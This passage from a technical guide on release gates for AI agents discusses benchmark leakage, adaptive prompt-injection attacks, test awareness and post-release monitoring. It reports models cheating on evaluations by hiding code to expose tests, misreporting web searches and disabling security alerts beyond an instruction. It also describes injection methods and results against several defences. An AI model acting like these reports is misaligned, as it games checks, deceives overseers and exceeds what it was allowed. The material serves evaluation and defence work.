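The correction can be harsh. On HumanEval, ERNIE passed all 164 problems, but the probe flagged 158 of them as leaked. ERNIE gets credit only for the other six, so its corrected score is 3.66%, the highest possible for a model with 158 flagged problems. At a gate with an 80% threshold, a candidate would fail if more than a fifth of its tasks were flagged, however good it was.

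An alternative is to leave the leaked items out of the total as well. Dividing each of ERNIE's 20 corrected scores by the share of items that remain gives an average of about 84. The same calculation gives the other models between 78 and 80, so ERNIE stays first. It therefore falls to last place because leaked items get zero credit, not because it did poorly on the remaining items.

ERNIE's score may still be inflated, because some of the remaining items probably leaked too. ERNIE can write out 158 problems from one file, so it very likely trained on the other six. GPQA-Main is more informative because most of its questions were not detected as leaked. ERNIE answered about 76% of the detected questions correctly but only 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's advantage may be entirely due to the leak. The detected questions could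 also be easier, which the researchers could check by comparing the other models' scores on the same two groups.

The correction can also be too lenient. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval but has different reference programs and stricter grading. The probe flagged only 6.1% of HumanEval+ items as leaked in ERNIE, because the model reproduced the questions but not the new reference programs. ERNIE's corrected score is therefore 78.66% on HumanEval+ but 3.66% on HumanEval, although it had seen almost all the questions in both. When the researchers counted an item as leaked if ERNIE reproduced the question alone, the leak rate on HumanEval+ rose to 98.8% and ERNIE's overall average fell to 60.93.

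Even this looser rule would miss a paraphrased leak. It also lowers every model's WinoGrande score by about ten points or more for matches that the researchers don't regard as evidence of leakage. That accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's small overall loss.

The Anti-Hack average is useful as a warning that a ranking may depend on leaked items, but it doesn't estimate what the model would have scored without them. A team needs new tasks to estimate that.

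### Three ways to count a tainted run

A run can also be contaminated during the test, when an agent looks up the answer or exploits the grader. The team can count such a run as a failure, discard it or accept it as a success. Suppose the shop's candidate completes 150 tasks without cheating, fails 30 and passes the other 20 by opening an answer file.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Score | Result at 80% |
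|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 150 of 200 (75%) | Fail |
| Discard | 150 of 180 (83%) | Pass |
| Accept as successes | 170 of 200 (85%) | Pass |

In June 2026, the choice greatly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) was measuring the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

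| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Accept as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate would put the model far ahead but is well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

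Discarding the runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also raises the score if an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, because most of the discarded runs would then have been failures anyway. Song's rule of excluding indeterminate runs from a quality score has the same weakness when those runs are concentrated in the hardest tasks.

How the shop treats a leak should depend on its cause. If the agent opened a file it had been told not to open, the run is a failure, because the shop doesn't want that behaviour with customers either. If the team accidentally put the answer in the order notes, the agent did nothing wrong by reading it, and the team should void the run, replace the task and test again. Accepting the result makes sense only if the agent could properly do the same thing after release.

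If a model cheats on a task it could have done honestly, counting the cheating as failure understates its ability. This is cautious when a gate checks whether a candidate is good enough, but risky when it checks whether a model is too capable to release without stronger safeguards. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

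### Repairing the gate

The team should close the source of the leak before it writes new tasks, or the new tasks will leak too. It should then retire every task the leak could have exposed, including near-copies, and not only those on which the candidate behaved suspiciously. If a contractor posted the whole folder of 200 tasks online, the team must retire all 200, even if the candidate can recite only 30.

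New tasks drawn at random from recent requests are a better replacement for the shop's leaked tasks than rewritten versions, because their mix will match what customers now ask. Rewriting takes less work, but Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that rewording and removing items tend to make a benchmark less useful and change its difficulty. Fang and colleagues change the facts in the document so that the memorized answer becomes wrong, for example by replacing Dubai with Mars. Most models scored lower on the rewritten datasets, but part of that drop may come from the strangeness of the new facts, because replacements chosen to contradict what the model had learned lowered scores more than random ones did.

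The team then runs the candidate and the baseline on the new tasks under the same conditions. Suppose the baseline completes 158 of them and the candidate completes 165. The candidate is probably the better version. If the baseline had completed 172 of the old tasks, many of them from memory, comparing the candidate's 165 with that score would suggest a regression, and rejecting the candidate on that basis would be a false block.

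Correcting a benchmark for leakage makes scores harder to compare if other test conditions change at the same time. In July 2026, Scale Labs changed the dataset for *SWE Atlas*, its set of programming benchmarks, after models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began looking up published fixes during the test. The same update raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500. The new dataset should lower scores and the higher limit may raise them, so a model's result from before the update can't be compared with a newer model's result from after it unless someone runs both models on the new dataset with the same limit.

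## What a passed security suite leaves untested

Suppose a candidate resists all 60 attempts in the shop's adversarial regression suite. Within the limits of those 60 attempts, this shows that the listed weaknesses have not reopened in this version with these tools and permissions. The check is useful because old faults do return, for instance when someone shortens the prompt and drops the line that fixed one. A stored suite is also easy enough to run on every change, and the team can compare versions because the cases stay the same.

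The comparison is weaker when the model changes. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) took 62 sequences of attack messages that had each beaten Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They replayed each sequence three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in 11.8% of trials on the other two.

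If a stored attack works two times in three on an unchanged model, a single run will pass a third of the time even though nothing was fixed. If a team collected its test cases from the old model's failures, most of those attacks may fail against a new model simply because attacks transfer poorly between models.

The new model may have weaknesses that tests built from the old model's failures don't cover. In one scenario that Jain and colleagues built, the model has to protect another user's password. Opus revealed it in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in three. In another, the attacker forges a conference paper's review scores. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. A team that moved from Opus to Gemini with a suite built from Opus's failures would see a large improvement but miss Gemini's weakness to forged scores.

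### What an attacker learns from a refusal

A stored suite consists of *static attacks*, which are fixed before the test. A real attacker can use *adaptive attacks*, revising each attempt after seeing how the system responded to the last one. A low attack success rate on the suite therefore doesn't estimate the risk from an attacker who adapts.

Suppose an attack on the shop's agent depends on five choices with four options each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations works. A suite of 60 combinations picked at random has about a 6% chance of including it. An attacker trying combinations blindly would need about 512 attempts on average. But if the agent's replies show whether each change brought the attacker closer, they can find the combination in at most 16 attempts by changing one choice at a time. The agent is equally weak in all three cases, so these differences come only from how the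 combinations are chosen.

Jain and colleagues measured this effect on 21 fixed scenarios. In each contest, an attacking model had up to 15 attempts and could see its earlier messages, the replies and feedback from the scorer. The defending model started every attempt from scratch. Each of the three models played both roles, which gave 945 contests. The table shows how often each defender would have failed if the test had stopped earlier.

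| Attempts allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A gate that scored only the first attempt would have recorded no failures for Opus or GPT-5.4. The overall rate was still rising at 15 attempts, so the last row isn't an upper limit. The abstract Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, shows the same pattern with slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

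More attempts could raise the attacker's success rate even if it learned nothing. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, the researchers ran three scenarios with and without the attacker's access to its earlier attempts, allowing 15 attempts either way. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with access and none of 36 without it. The sample is small, and Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

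In another experiment, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no memory of earlier attempts and 17 of 54 when it did. If a customer can open a new chat after every refusal, the shop should test the defender without that memory.

### Defences that looked strong on fixed attacks

Published defences against prompt injection show a similar gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo. They used the benchmark's own static attacks and six automated adaptive methods, which revise an injection after observing what the agent did. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, this rate averaged 21.7% across the defences with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B,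 the gap was 11.5 points.

He and colleagues compared static attacks on 420 cases with adaptive attacks on only 40, drawn from a "vulnerable subset", because the adaptive attacks took too many resources to run on all 420. Cases picked for vulnerability might give a higher rate under static attacks as well. The size of that effect is unknown, but running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would measure it. The paper also presents its own defence, which gives He and colleagues a reason to show that the others fail.

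Still, the result agrees in direction with a broader October 2025 study by Nasr and others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks in that study succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

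### Google's tests of successive Gemini versions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind has applied adaptive attacks to successive versions of Gemini. In the reported tests, a user's conversation contains a private detail, such as a passport number, and the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted text. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a tool call that sends the detail to the attacker. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same planted text has to work in many different ones. The team therefore uses automated methods to develop the text on one set of invented conversations and measures its success on another.

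Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist adversarial attacks, then tested it on a stored set of 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old version and 18% on the new one. A release gate with only this suite would have shown a large improvement. Google then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. Two of the methods, TAP and Actor-Critic, refine attacks written in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random tokens.

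| Where the attacker plants the text | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar invitation | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar invitation | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar invitation | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without these further attacks. The 18% and the 94.6% measure different things, since the first is an average over a whole set and the second is the rate for the best attack a method found, which is the one a real attacker would send.

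The training lowered the six rates in the table by 47 points on average, but it is less clear how far the protection extends. Google included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool. TAP's rate fell by 46 points on email but only five on the calendar, as one would expect if the model had learned to protect a particular tool. Beam Search's rate, however, fell further on the calendar than on email. The training and test attacks used the same methods, so the results don't show how Gemini 2.5 would handle an unfamiliar one.

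These rates are for the model alone, and the public product has other safeguards. Adding a warning to the prompt, for example, cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%.

Google's later publications don't support relying on one round of testing. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) finds that Gemini 2.0 resisted Actor-Critic and Beam Search attacks better than Gemini 1.5 did, but that Gemini 2.0's improved abilities also helped attackers who used natural-language methods such as TAP. Gavish wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026) that prompt injection is not a problem that one solves and moves on from.

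### How an attack suite leaks

Attack cases can leak into training, as ordinary tasks can, but developers often add them on purpose to teach a model or filter to resist attacks. Suppose the shop's agent gives in to six of the 60 attempts, and the team trains a filter on those six. The next candidate may resist all 60 because the filter recognises the six wordings. If the filter recognises nothing else, about six of 60 new attempts of the same kind would still succeed.

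He and colleagues think this partly explains why defences that rely on training failed. Their developers took the training examples from a handful of templates, so the models learned to reject those styles of attack but remained open to others. All the defences they tested also judge whether the text looks or behaves like an injection, so an attacker can evade them by rewording the text while keeping the same goal. Their own defence instead trains the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which an attacker's rewording doesn't change. With this defence, they report average attack success rates of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models.

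A change to the prompt can also protect against only some attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. In the two scenarios where the attacker claims false authority, they fell from 23 of 90 to none, so a suite containing only those scenarios would have missed all the attacks that still worked. In the password scenario, successful attacks stayed at 18 of 45.

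### Checks outside the model

Some defences work whether or not the model detects an attack. For instance, the shop's refund tool can reject any refund above 50 pounds, even if an attack has led the agent to request one.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared a check of this kind with more fragile defences. The researchers put three secrets in the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking program, also built on Gemini, made ten attempts per round and refined those that came closest to revealing the secrets. After 25 rounds, none of the five single defences without an output filter had leaked more than part of the protected material. All five later leaked severely, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277.

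The output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the instructions, still worked after 500 rounds. The researchers ran it three times on its own and three times with the other defences, and reported no leaks in 15,000 attempts, although six runs of 5,000 attempts would make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attempts caused leaks, none of them severe.

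If the 15,000 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.02%. But each attempt built on earlier ones, so it is safer to count the six campaigns. With no success in six, the upper bound on the chance that another campaign would succeed is 39%. Even that bound applies only to the attacker the researchers sampled, which used one model, about 40 strategies and single messages instead of conversations. An attacker with a better method could succeed every time without contradicting the result.

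The filter and the scorer both look for exact pieces of text, so a reply that revealed a secret in encoded or reworded form could pass the filter and still be scored as safe. The attacking program used the same score to choose which attempts to refine, so it was unlikely to build on an attempt that produced an encoded leak. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge that their matching misses such leaks.

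Reading the code that enforces a fixed limit gives better evidence that the limit holds than any number of attempts to get past it. If the refund tool rejects every amount above 50 pounds, and the agent has no other route to the payment system, no wording will produce a 90-pound refund. But the limit doesn't stop an attacker from talking the agent into a 40-pound refund that the shop doesn't owe.

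Checks that must judge whether an action is appropriate are harder to assess by reading. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most of these systems mainly on static attacks, and propose a protocol for adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the policy and looks for ways around it. Testers report the attack success rate, how much ordinary work the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval and how much the check costs to run.

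The first system tested was Progent, which compares each tool call with a set of permissions. The test used part of AgentDojo and a small open-weight agent, and was repeated three times.

| Condition | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack designed for it | 2.6% | 25.8% |

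Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks, but the agent also completed considerably less ordinary work. The last row is weaker evidence because the special attack was a single template that disguised the forbidden action as routine, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They wrote the template with knowledge of Progent but didn't revise it in response to the agent's behaviour, so the test is little guide to how Progent would perform against an attacker who adapts. The work is not peer reviewed, and the researchers' company builds its own products on this kind of defence. Checks outside the model may well withstand attacks better than the model's own judgement, but this run supports that only modestly.

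### Attack families that developers never see

The shop can keep its stored suite and add two tests that cover what the suite misses. One uses *withheld attack families*, which are groups of attacks that share a strategy or a point of entry. Withholding a whole family is much stricter than withholding a few wordings of a known attack. For example, someone outside the development team might write attacks that use photographs and tell the developers only whether the candidate passed.

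OpenAI has used a version of this test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trained against several defending models while they learned to resist it. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, but held back the stronger half of one set of attacks, one dataset from each area of work (such as web search), and all of agentic coding, in which an agent works on software with files and tools.

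GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in a stored set from a 2025 competition, after staff corrected one grading error. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in the withheld material. A gate that used only the competition set would have missed the remaining failures. Part of the gap exists because the strongest attacks were held back, and Wallace and colleagues say that faulty labels and grading sometimes keep any model from a perfect score. However, GPT-Red generated both the strong withheld attacks and the training attacks, so any strategy it never produces would be missing from both. All the figures come from OpenAI.

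As with held-out tasks, once developers have studied a withheld family to make a repair, the whole family should move to the stored suite and a new withheld family should replace it.

### An adaptive attacker with a stated budget

The other addition is an adaptive attacker. Its result means little unless the team also records the attacker's resources, including the number of attempts, the attacking model, the feedback the attacker receives and the information it has about the defences.

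The number of attempts can greatly affect the result. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5, against which adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. A team can't work out the later figures from the first. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 would be over 99%, so some targets must be much harder than others.

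The choice of attacking model matters about as much. Jain and colleagues ran 945 contests, 315 with each attacker. Opus won 53, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. A team that switched its attacker from Opus to GPT-5.4 could see the success rate fall by two thirds without any change to the tested agent. To compare two versions, it should run the same attacker with the same budget against both. The three attackers together also found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they had three times as many contests.

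The attacker's budget should include practice. GPT-Red tried out its messages on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order. Blocking a customer after ten suspicious messages would not stop an attacker who had already made the failed attempts on a simulation.

For the shop, a reasonable start would be 60 campaigns of up to 100 attempts each, divided among the forbidden effects. If none succeeded and the campaigns were independent, the 4.9% upper bound on the success rate for 60 single attempts would apply to whole campaigns by that attacker with that budget. The campaigns would take up to 6,000 runs of the agent, costing $180 at the three cents per run in Bhardwaj's experiments, or $30,000 at five dollars, not counting the attacking model. To limit this cost,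 the team could run the stored suite on every change and the campaigns only on candidates that have passed everything else.

The shop still needs the stored suite alongside the adaptive attacker. When Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three attack methods each, attacks developed against the undefended model did better than adaptive ones in eight of the 24 combinations, perhaps because the defence gave the attacker misleading feedback. The suite also preserves successful attacks from the adaptive campaigns. If a campaign opens a stranger's order, the shop rejects the candidate and adds the messages that worked to the suite.

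The budget should reflect what an attacker could gain, which may be more than the 50-pound limit suggests, because an attack text that worked on the shop's agent could be reused on many orders. Shi and colleagues put the cost of developing a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10, and the same text worked in many different conversations.

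## What a recorded pass claims and when it lapses

Suppose the shop's candidate completes 168 of the 200 held-out tasks and resists every attack, and the team files the result as a pass. Someone who opens the file six months later and finds only the word "pass" can't tell which agent passed, what it could do or how hard anyone tried to break it. A pass is a conditional claim, so the shop should write out the conditions:

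> The agent in release manifest 12 completed 168 of 200 held-out tasks (84%, with a plausible range of 78% to 88%). It resisted all 60 stored attack attempts and all 60 campaigns by the attacking model named in this record, each of up to 100 attempts. It could only read the signed-in customer's orders and issue refunds of up to 50 pounds. The results met the thresholds the shop set before the tests: at least 160 completed tasks and no successful attacks. They apply to the agent's work with customers only while the listed assumptions hold.

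| Assumption | Evidence for it | Event that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in service is the one in the manifest | Version numbers logged with each conversation | The supplier changes the model, or someone edits the prompt |
| It has the same tools | The tool list in the manifest | The shop adds a tool for changing addresses |
| Its permissions are no wider | The permission table and the refund tool's code | The refund limit rises to 100 pounds |
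| Neither the model nor its developers had seen the tasks | Access logs and leak checks | The team finds that the tasks were online before the test |
| Attackers are no stronger than the ones in the test | The stored suite, a withheld attack family and the campaigns | Someone publishes a new kind of attack |
| Customers ask for the same things in the same proportions | A random draw from recent requests | The shop starts selling furniture, or Christmas arrives |
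| The grader's verdicts are right | A sample that staff graded independently | An audit finds a missed violation |
| The agent behaves in the test as it does with customers | A comparison of test runs with real conversations | A new model recognises the test, or the two sets of results diverge |

Some of these events affect only part of the claim. A new attack puts the security result in doubt until the team has tested the agent against it, but the task score is still valid. If the tasks leak onto the web after the test, the old pass is also still valid, but the team can't use those tasks on the next candidate. If they were online before the test, the pass may never have been valid, and the shop should withdraw it.

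Other events, such as an unannounced model update or a slow drift in customers' requests, happen without warning. The shop should therefore give each pass an expiry date, perhaps three months away, even if nothing seems to have changed. On that date, the shop can rerun the gate without switching the agent off. If the privacy of customers' addresses depends on the assumption in doubt, it can turn off order lookups until the rerun is finished.

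### Models that recognise a test

The last assumption in the table is the hardest to support, because a model may notice that the shop's test orders are made up. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

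Whether a model recognises a test matters to a gate only if recognition changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this conflicts. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. A model like this could cause false passes.

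OpenAI's latest evidence suggests the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They ran six models on a test of whether an agent respects warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning included references to being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

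The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Still, a gate built on this test would be more likely to block good candidates than to pass bad ones.

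OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank two versions correctly even if both scores are too low, which is a reason to trust the comparison with the baseline more than the score itself. But if the candidate recognises tests more often than the baseline does, the comparison is biased too.

Other studies disagree about how much a model's behavior depends on whether it believes it is being watched or tested. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Compliance differed by about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model, between a prompt that suggested monitoring and one that ruled it out. A release gate doesn't tell the model whether it is being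 monitored, so the effect there may be smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that stated they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The shop can't use any of these studies to correct its own results, because the direction and size of the effect vary with the model and the test.

A release gate can't rely on the model to mention that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) partly separated test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs would. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple check that compares how often a model mentions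 being tested in safety tests and in live traffic. A higher rate in the tests suggests that they look artificial, but the report warns that a low rate doesn't prove the model hasn't noticed. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often. A gate should be able to record that outcome too.

### Replaying real conversations

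Building a test from real use can make it harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message and had the candidate model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model was released, they applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the two rates.

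In 13 cases where the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. When researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised the standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Williams and colleagues report that replays were identified as tests about as often as real traffic was.

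The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but claims to have searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one, including its tools. They estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

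The shop could replay a few hundred recent conversations, with customers' permission, in addition to running its held-out tasks. It would need stand-in tools that return what the real ones would have returned on the day of each conversation. OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that even a replay is artificial, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

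### How many passed versions are bad

Even if every assumption seems to hold, some passed versions will be bad. How many depends on the share of candidates that are bad (b), the share of bad candidates that the gate catches (d) and the share of good candidates that it wrongly blocks (f):

share of passed versions that are bad = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of candidates are bad, and the gate blocks 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 of the 100 bad ones and 855 of the 900 good ones pass. So 20 of the 875 passed versions, or 2.3%, are bad.

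Suppose that leaked tasks cut the catch rate to 30%. The gate then passes 70 bad candidates instead of 20, and the share of passing candidates that are bad rises to 70 out of 925, or 7.6%. Each record looks the same as before, with a score above the threshold and no successful attack. The leak is also hard to detect from the overall pass rate, because in a year with 40 candidates the shop would expect 37 passes instead of 35.

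| Share of candidates that are bad | Bad share of passes if the gate catches 80% | Bad share of passes if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 24.0% |

The same gate therefore gives less assurance about a risky change than about a safe one. If switching to a new model causes problems more often than making small prompt edits, a pass after a switch is weaker evidence that the version works than a pass after an edit, even if the scores are identical.

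The shop doesn't know these rates, but it can estimate the catch rate by putting deliberately broken versions through the gate. If the gate caught 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. If 10% of candidates were bad, between 0.7% and 4.9% of passed versions would then be bad. This range may be too optimistic, because planted faults are often easier to catch than unintended ones.

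### What an outsider needs to check a pass

An outsider can judge a pass only if the record covers what went wrong as well as what went right.

| Entry | What the shop should record |
|---|---|
| Versions | The release manifest, the grader's version and the dates of the tests |
| Data provenance | Where the tasks came from, who labelled them, how well the labellers agreed and how often the team has used the set |
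| Leak checks | The method, date and result for each route by which answers could leak |
| Trial counts | Runs per case, the attacker's budget, invalid runs and every earlier submission |
| Failures | The number of failed tasks of each kind, and the logs of all violations |
| Overrides | Who accepted a known failure, why and until when |
| Untested areas | For example, messages in Welsh, or instructions hidden in photographs |

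Angulo and colleagues propose a form for reporting leaks, with a separate entry for each of their five types. Each entry is "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable", and an "unknown" needs a reason. Some of the shop's entries will be unknown because only its supplier can see the training data. If an entry is unknown only because the team hasn't read the logs of its own test runs, that is neglect, and a reader should treat it differently.

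Current practice falls well short of this. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and none addressed all five types of leak. Only 13% fully described the test set-up, including the budget and the number of attempts. The audit took one evaluation from each document and its coders often disagreed, so the percentages are approximate.

The entry on test recognition should also state which kind of awareness the testers measured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead without this detail. For example, "the agent never mentioned a test" is a much weaker claim than "the agent behaved the same way in 300 replayed conversations".

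Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that a form can make a missing claim easy to notice but can't prevent a false one. The shop could give an auditor a hash of the task file before the test, so the auditor could later confirm that nobody had swapped the tasks. The auditor could then rerun 20 randomly chosen tasks on the frozen candidate. If the supplier has retired the model by then, only the saved logs remain, so the agent must not be able to edit them. Angulo and colleagues note that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found altered transcripts. The shop should give the text of the failed tasks only to the auditor, because publishing it would leak the test.

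### Catching a false pass after release

A *limited rollout*, or canary release, gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users while the rest keep the old one. Song requires one after any improvement measured in simulation, because simulators and graders can share blind spots. A limited rollout also avoids test recognition, since the conversations are real.

A small rollout is a good check on general quality but a poor way to find rare or deliberately triggered harm. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 conversations a day and gives the new agent 5% of them, or 100. If the new agent resolves 76% of requests and the old one 84%, staff would need to grade about 420 conversations from each to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. That takes less than five days. But if the new agent opens a stranger's order once in 1,000 conversations, the shop would have to wait 30 days for a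 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small rollout may also attract no attackers, in which case it won't show how the agent responds to them.

Monitoring has to cover the rest. A program can check every entry in the refund ledger against the 50-pound limit and every order lookup against the signed-in account, so the shop doesn't need to sample these. The quality of replies is harder to monitor. Song classifies every live run by matching it to a known scenario and grading it against that scenario's expected outcome. Clusters of runs that match no scenario go to experts. At the shop, a cluster of questions about assembling furniture would show that customers' requests had changed and that the held-out tasks no longer represented them. People should also grade a random sample of live runs, because the grader that wrongly passed a candidate may pass the same fault in service.

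OpenAI points out that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. The shop should therefore log blocked refunds as well as completed ones. A sudden rise in blocked 90-pound refunds would be a warning even though no money had left the shop.

If monitoring finds a serious fault, the shop rolls back to the previous manifest. It should rehearse the rollback and decide in advance which events trigger it. In Song's example, a breach can automatically remove the agent's permission to publish reviews, so the reviews wait for a person. A rollback can't undo the leak of an address, and it may leave behind notes that the new version wrote to a shared memory. It is impossible if the supplier has retired the old model.

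The team must then find out why the gate missed the fault. Song distinguishes three cases. If a rule and a scenario both covered the situation, the fault lies in the agent or its information sources. If only a rule covered it, the team writes the missing scenario. If no rule covered it, the owner of the policy has to decide what the agent should have done.

In one OpenAI incident, for example, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. A test case based on this incident would give the same instruction and check whether the alerts still worked. A harmless counterpart would check that the agent stopped sending its own messages.

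Some evidence suggests that such cases help beyond the original incident. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions, and wrote new tests based on the failures. It reports that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI rebuilt other safeguards at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

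These checks can also show how well the gate is working, but only slowly. With 40 candidates a year and the rates above, the shop would expect about one false pass a year from a sound gate and about three from the leaky one. A single year's count could easily be the same for both.

### What EU and US rules require

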